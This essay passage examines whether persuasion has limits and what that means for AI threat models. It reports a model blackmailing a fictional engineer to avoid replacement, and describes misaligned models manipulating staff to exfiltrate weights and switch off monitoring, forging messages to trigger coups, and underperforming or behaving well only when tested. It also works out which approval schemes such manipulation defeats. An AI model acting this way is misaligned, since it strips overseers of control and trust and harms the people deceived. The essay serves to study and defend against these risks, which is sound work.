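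Past physical treatments meant to change people's sexuality mostly changed its strength. When doctors gave testosterone to seven gay men with psychosis, the men's sex drive increased but its direction did not change, and they had more sex with men. The doctors took this as a sign that homosexuality had a psychological cause. Decades later, after psychological treatments had also failed, many people concluded the opposite. Both groups took the failure of one crude method as evidence about every method of that kind.

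Doctors also offered lobotomy to people they called "sex psychopaths", according to *A brief historic overview of sexual and gender diversity in neuroscience*. In the 1960s and 1970s, surgeons in West Germany destroyed a small part of the hypothalamus, a region involved in sexual drive, in about 70 men. *Psychiatric and Neuropsychological Findings After Stereotactic Hypothalamotomy* (Dieckmann, Schneider-Jonietz and Schneider, 1988) reported on 14 sexually aggressive offenders. Their sex drive fell, but the structure of their sexuality stayed the same. Because these men were violent offenders, the results are weak evidence about gay men in particular, but here too doctors reduced desire without redirecting it.

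The ethical failings of this work also make its results unreliable. Payer (2015) notes that patients in Germany and Slovakia faced imprisonment when they had such operations, so their consent was hardly free and they had a strong reason to report that they were cured. Dieckmann and colleagues called objections to the surgery unjustified, although only eight of their 14 patients had a thorough psychiatric and psychological examination afterwards. Critics had already called in 1979 for a halt to the operations until their benefits and side effects were clearer. They considered the theory behind the surgery and the grounds for choosing patients questionable. Hormone treatment was also used coercively. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of homosexual acts, and he accepted oestrogen treatment to avoid prison.

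A safe and effective drug for changing sexual orientation would raise different questions. Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu argued that the law should protect children from such treatments, but that an adult's voluntary use might be permissible in rare cases and under strict conditions. Bradfield (2021), in *Sexual identity or religious freedom*, argues that answering the same question requires looking closely at the person's circumstances and the surrounding society. For example, a man might ask for the drug only because his family would otherwise disown him. Vierra and Earp warn against basing gay rights on the claim that orientation cannot change. People can change their religion, and the law still protects them from religious discrimination.

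### Evidence that would not require harm

Researchers could learn more about the limits of persuasion without trying to change anyone's sexual orientation. A trial could recruit people who want to be calmer or better organised, and randomly assign each of them an old language model, a current one or an experienced human as a coach. The researchers would follow everyone for two years, using questionnaires and ratings from friends. If the more skilful coaches produced larger lasting changes, past human failures would be a weaker guide to what AI could do. If a model much better at changing opinions was no better at changing personality, a limit would look more likely.

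The argument about combining persuaders could also be tested by having AI persuaders with very different styles each discuss a different policy with the same people. If the people who resisted one style usually resisted the others, combining styles would add little. Repeating the proposal game with newer models would show whether better planning makes them more persuasive to humans, especially to those who think carefully before choosing.

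For attraction, the evidence should come from observation. Researchers could regularly survey people whose attractions shift on their own and check whether the shifts tend to follow particular experiences. If nothing in people's lives predicted the shifts, that would be evidence for a limit on persuasion. If some experience predicted them, and the pattern held in new groups, a persuader might be able to use it, although the experience could be a result of the shift rather than its cause. Doctors could also ask about attraction when patients take hormones or have brain treatment for unrelated medical reasons. A clear change in the direction of these patients' attraction would show that adult attraction can change, but not that words could change it.

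## What AI threat models require people to change

There may be some dispositions that no persuader can change, but this makes AI less dangerous only if harmful uses of persuasion require changing them. Whether they do depends on the threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about. The table covers five threat models that AI risk researchers discuss.

| Threat model | What has to change | Effect of resistant dispositions |
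|---|---|---|
| An insider grants access or approves a decision | One person's belief about one request, then one act | Almost none |
| Officials or soldiers back a seizure of power | What they expect others to do, then whom they obey | Slow it, or block it if enough people are loyal |
| Voters shift in a close election | The votes of a small minority | Almost none |
| The public's preferences drift over decades | Habits and attitudes, perhaps values | Slow it, but people could lose power without changing |
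| Children form values with AI companions | Beliefs, loyalties and values that have not yet settled | Protect attraction and much of personality, but little else |

Dispositions that resist persuasion would be a better defence if an AI had to make nearly everyone stop wanting what they want now, but none of the five threat models requires that.

### An insider who grants access

The insider scenario requires the least change in people. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses its newest model internally before releasing it. The model is misaligned, meaning it pursues a goal its developers did not intend. To escape their control, it needs to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to an outside server. Hacking the company's computers may be difficult, so the model tries to manipulate the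 employees who have access to them.

In one version, the model helps researchers with safety work until they trust it, and then asks for wider access to speed up the research. When someone hesitates to switch off the monitoring, it replies that delay could mean preventable suffering and points to its good record. In another version, employees become convinced that the model has moral rights and that the safety measures violate those rights. They help it escape because they believe this is the right thing to do.

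A researcher who grants a misaligned model access may be as careful and committed to safety as before. She is wrong only about what the model will do with the access, and she agrees partly because she is committed to safety. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that such an AI would be unlike a pushy salesman because its advice would usually be good. People would therefore have sound reasons to follow it, and they would have to notice the one harmful suggestion among hundreds of useful ones.

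Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *Persuasion Undermining Control*, asked selected researchers to estimate the risk of several scenarios in which AI influences the people who develop, oversee or regulate it. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenarios were riskiest, mainly because they disagreed about how effective AI persuasion would be.

### One person in three hundred

Suppose any of 300 employees could give the model the access it needs, and each has a 1% chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one complies is about 95%.

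If two people must approve each request and each has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that both comply is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. With 300 independent pairs, the chance that at least one pair complies is only about 3%. But this protection depends on how the company chooses the pairs and whether people decide independently.

| Situation, if each person complies with probability 1% | Chance that the AI succeeds |
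|---|---|
| Any one of 300 people is enough | 95% |
| 300 fixed pairs, everyone decides independently | 3% |
| 300 fixed pairs, but if one member complies, the other does so half the time | 78% |
| Any two of 300 people are enough, and the AI can choose them | 80% |
| The same trick fools either all 300 people or none | 1% |
| The AI asks one person at a time, and a tenth of those who refuse raise the alarm | 9% |

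Two people's decisions are not independent if they share information or pressure. If two colleagues have read the same forged report and face the same deadline, whatever convinces one may well convince the other. The second may also approve the request because the first did. Multiplying 1% by 1% is correct only if the second person checks everything from scratch.

Dependence across the whole company can have the opposite effect. If everyone has had the same training and would react to a trick in the same way, trying it 300 times gives the AI no better chance of success than trying it once. The AI would do better to vary its approach.

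The 80% figure shows that requiring two approvals achieves little if the AI can find two willing people and send the request to them. A company can prevent this by assigning the second approver at random. Reporting also helps a great deal if the warning arrives before the AI has approached everyone.

Dispositions affect this calculation only by changing the 1% chance that any one person complies. If the staff were unusually stubborn and that chance were 0.1%, the chance of finding at least one compliant person among 300 would still be about 26%.

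### Officials and soldiers

A coup seems to require deeper changes, because officers have sworn loyalty to the state and risk their lives by breaking that oath. But Linch points out that persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do, and that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, as when each general is convinced that all the others support a coup.

Suppose each of ten generals would join a coup only if he expected at least six of the others to join. If they all expect the others to stay loyal, none will join. If an AI forges messages that convince each general that seven others have joined, all ten may join without changing their opinion of the government. Even if three generals would never join, the coup could still go ahead, because each of the other seven would have the six companions he requires. If four would never join, the other six would each have only five companions,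 and the coup might collapse once they found out. Firm loyalty can therefore block a coup, but only if enough people share it and can learn what the others are really doing.

Real coups often work similarly. The political scientist Naunihal Singh concluded in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers facing a coup attempt try above all to end up on the same side as their colleagues. Plotters therefore hurry to seize the broadcasting station to make success look inevitable.

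AI might also reduce the number of people plotters need. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes AI workers that are loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and coups carried out with military AI. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but their refusal matters less if machines can replace them. Plotters would then need to persuade the officials who decide, perhaps years earlier, to buy such machines and who choose who controls them, a decision that could look like ordinary military spending.

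*Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that an AI could seek power by supporting human allies instead of converting opponents. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon show that one person can take over a country. An AI could back many ambitious people at once, drop those who failed and put more effort into those who made progress. It would not have to make anyone ambitious. The essay also suggests that an AI could gain power faster by winning over the head of an AI company, since the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to a large part of humanity.

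The essay describes a friend's objection that societies, unlike computers, notice strange events and push back. Its answer, that dictators have succeeded anyway, shows that such takeovers are possible but is weak evidence of how often they succeed. Most people who want to rule a country fail, and a list of successful dictators leaves them out. Backing many candidates would improve the odds, but it would also give the authorities more chances to discover the plan.

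In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the forum writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company account for about 8%, which is low because a government could see the company growing too powerful and stop it. The figures rest largely on gut feeling, but they suggest that persuasion would matter most if a company leader used it to convince officials that there was no need to act, since getting people to do nothing is usually easier than getting them to rebel.

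Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that a rogue AI could overthrow governments by military force, and thinks that talk of it may alienate the officials who could make military AI safer. This doubt is more about hard power than persuasion. Persuading a few generals would not be enough if the AI still could not supply, move and command an army.

### Voters in a close election

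A voter can switch candidates without any change in character. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million. If 269 Bush voters had chosen Al Gore instead, Gore would have won.

A company that runs a popular chatbot would not need to be very persuasive to have an effect of that kind. Suppose half of all voters use the chatbot and it moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. That is 0.5% of the electorate, and because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by one percentage point. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of hidden persuasion had an effect of about this size on views of an economic policy, though people probably hold their choice of candidate more firmly.

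Party loyalty is an obstacle for anyone who wants a landslide. It makes little difference in a close race, because the persuader can leave loyal voters alone. The greater difficulties are that nobody knows in advance exactly where an election will be close, that users might notice the AI's bias, and that the other side can use AI too.

### A public that slowly changes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slower threat. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need people as employees and customers. If AI does more of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Something similar could happen to culture as AI produces more of the stories, news and advice that shape people's ideas. No AI has to plan this, because people and organisations that refuse to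 hand over work fall behind those that do.

Much of this argument requires no change in what people want. A population could keep all its present values and still lose the power to act on them. Stable preferences might even speed up that loss, because people who have always wanted security, comfort and success would have good reasons to accept each new service.

The part about culture does involve changing preferences, so the evidence on resistant traits matters more. Decades of AI-written films probably wouldn't change exclusive sexual attraction, but they might change attitudes, judging by the change in American opinion on homosexuality. Slow change gives people time to notice it and object. But people whose preferences have changed may not want the old ones back, which makes the drift hard to correct.

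The forum commenter who raised conversion therapy expected that AI able to change preferences at will would arrive too late to matter. A comment on *Slightly super persuasion will do* gives another reason to expect this. Evolution has long favoured persuasive humans, so AI may surpass humans at mathematics and programming well before it surpasses them at persuasion. If AI then improves very rapidly by doing its own research, the resulting system would have many ways to defeat humanity besides persuasion.

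This is a strong objection to worrying about AI that remakes everyone's desires, but it is much weaker against the insider scenario, where a model needs one employee to believe one false thing on one day. Another exchange in the same discussion shows why timing matters. Someone asked what an AI would do with power if it could not yet keep factories and power stations running without people. The reply was that it would convince everyone that researchers had solved AI safety, speed up robot production, and take over once the robots could do the work. In that story, persuasion happens before the AI can do without people, and it changes a single belief, about whether AI is safe.

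### Children with AI companions

*Slightly super persuasion will do* suggests that if adults prove too hard to persuade, an AI could turn to children, as religions have always done. In a 2025 survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media, 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds had already used an AI companion at least once.

Judging by the evidence on upbringing, an AI companion would probably have little lasting effect on personality or attraction. But a companion that taught children whom to trust, what their country stood for or whether AI deserved rights would be acting on their beliefs and loyalties, which families and schools do influence.

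A companion might also influence children for longer than parents do, because it could go with them when they leave home, but a teenager who gets bored with it can delete it. If Byrnes is right about why parental influence fades, a young adult will also drop a companion's lessons when living by them feels bad, unless the companion remains a large source of comfort and approval.

No study has followed children who grew up with AI companions into adulthood, because the products are too new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which AI products designed to keep users engaged, including some companions, fostered dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous acts. These harms are serious, but they do not show that a companion can shape a child's values for life. Doing so would take ten or fifteen years, which makes it a poor plan for an AI that needs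 results soon, though a more plausible one for a government willing to wait.

### Stable motives as levers

Resistant dispositions could even help a manipulator, because a person whose wants changed every week would be hard to plan for. If someone has put her family's security first for thirty years, a manipulator can be fairly sure that an appeal to that security will get her attention.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most successful persuasion works this way and needs no trickery. The easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them why. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson's rise in the United States Senate in the 1950s. Seniority largely determined who sat on which committee, and many senators had seats they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable, persuaded senators to exchange them, and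 gained influence each time someone got a better one. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed votes for a local project. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still accepted his deals.

An AI could search for such deals among millions of people. Each person might gain from a deal and still prefer that the AI not become so powerful. But anyone who refused would lose the whole benefit while hardly slowing the AI down, since others would accept. Competition between AIs might limit their power, although Binder thinks a small lead could grow because each successful deal brings more information and influence.

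In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They complained that participants in tests of AI persuasion usually lose nothing by being persuaded, or are asked to give a small bonus to charity, which many people do gladly anyway. The complaint also applies to most later experiments, including the contest in which AI raised more money than professional canvassers, so those results neither confirm nor refute the prediction.

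Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, two kinds of danger remain. The first is Binder's deals, which do not require anyone to act against their interests. The second is deception, because humans are already skilled enough to trick people into harming themselves. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, much of it from fraud. An AI no more skilful than a good fraudster could approach far more people, and some of the threat models require only that.

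Blackmail also relies on a motive that does not change. Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic tests in which Claude Opus 4 tried to avoid replacement by blackmailing a fictional engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios. It threatened to reveal an affair, which gave it leverage only as long as the engineer wanted the affair kept secret. The tests measured how often the model attempted blackmail, but did not measure whether a real engineer would have given in. Dassanayake and colleagues count bribery and blackmail as manipulation, whereas Linch leaves out crude threats and simple payments.

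Stable motives also help defenders. Banks require two signatures on large payments because they can predict that some employees will be tempted. A person who has always reported odd requests will probably report the next one. Predictability helps the manipulator mainly when he has many people to choose from and can approach only those whose motives suit him.

### The case for giving persuasion priority

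Linch draws a stronger conclusion than most people who work on AI safety, who tend to treat persuasion as one risk among many. Linch ranks it among the most important capabilities to worry about. The case, published by Forethought in December 2026, has five steps:

1. AI persuasion is within the human range today.
2. It could go well beyond the best humans, and is reasonably likely to do so soon.
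3. Superhuman persuasion is a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable routes to an AI takeover.
4. It could be catastrophic even without a takeover, by making people believe false things while they are deciding how to handle advanced AI, or by fixing preferences that they would have rejected after better reflection.
5. People should therefore do much more to reduce and counteract it.

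The evidence on sexual orientation has little bearing on the first three steps, because convincing a security officer or a minister does not require changing whom they are attracted to. It is slightly more relevant to the fourth, because preferences that resist change are also hard for an AI to replace. But most of the preferences that matter for that step are about how to govern AI and what future to aim for. Few people have held views on these questions for long, so those views may be easy to change.

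The second step is the weakest, because nobody knows whether AI will soon become better than the best politicians at building trust over years. The conclusion could hold even if it does not, since an AI that only matched a good human professional could still be dangerous if it worked on thousands of people at once.

### What companies and the EU test

Google has treated manipulation as a possible source of severe harm since September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, sets thresholds at which a model could become dangerous without extra safeguards. The threshold for manipulation is the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Google raises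 security to level 2+*. Google recommends stronger protection against theft for models that reach this threshold, but still calls it exploratory.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People used a scale from 0 to 100 to give their view of a public policy, their preferred split between two investments or their preference between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with the model, which had a hidden goal and, in half of these conversations, instructions to use tactics such as guilt and fear. Everyone then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus of about $3.

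On policies and investments, the model changed more people's minds than the cards did and increased some kinds of action, but its results on supplements were mixed. In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but the two versions were about equally effective. Results also varied widely between countries. India differed from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another.

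The test measured opinions and small acts immediately after one conversation. Participants then learned the truth in a debriefing, so the test gives no information about lasting change. Akbulut and colleagues kept the stakes low because causing real harm in an experiment would be wrong.

*Google's Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again gives manipulation its own assessment. It places manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, and deals with loss of control separately. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise describes the threshold as a way to track models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations. This fits the voter scenario better than the insider one, in which the model itself manipulates the developer's staff.

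OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion as a possible severe risk in its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, but removed it in April 2025. The company said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that it would rely on rules against political manipulation and on investigating misuse. Its earlier tests did not measure lasting change either. Contractors rated arguments its models had written, and in other tests a model tried to persuade a second model to give it money or say a code word.

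The European Union addresses manipulation by AI through a ban and a voluntary code. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits AI that uses subliminal or deceptive techniques, or exploits vulnerable people, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should always assess. It covers attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers, including voters, officials and insiders. By signing the code, OpenAI agreed to assess a risk that it dropped from its own framework. The code calls for up-to-date evaluations but does not prescribe a particular test of manipulation or require developers to check whether people are still influenced months later.

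Other tests measure only whether models try to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models agree to argue for conspiracy theories and other harmful positions. A model that refuses is safer, but one that tries may still fail to convince anyone.

The most useful test of lasting change would follow people for months. Lasting change hardly matters in the insider scenario, so testers there need to measure how often a model can get a trained employee to break a rule once. Dassanayake and colleagues propose that companies address this in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that using a system will not create an unacceptable risk. They describe three ways to make the argument.

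A company could try to show that the model cannot manipulate its staff. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 0.1% of attempts at each task. To show this, testers would need about 4,600 independent attempts with no successes (0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ is about 1%). Even then, a model with a 0.1% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

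A company might instead show that the model lacks an ability that manipulation requires, such as understanding what other people think. But o3 persuaded people in the proposal game though it rarely asked what they knew or wanted, so weakness at understanding others is poor evidence of safety. A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognised the test.

If a model can manipulate people, the company has to show that it can keep the model under control. It could monitor conversations for signs of manipulation, limit what the model can tell employees and how, and train staff to recognise attempts. Requiring a second approval from someone chosen at random would also help, as long as that person did not rely on the same information from the model.

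The remaining option is to show that the model would not try to manipulate anyone even if it could. Dassanayake and colleagues consider current methods largely insufficient for this. Testers can give a model an opportunity to manipulate someone and observe what it does, but a model that detects signs of a test may behave well only when those signs are present.
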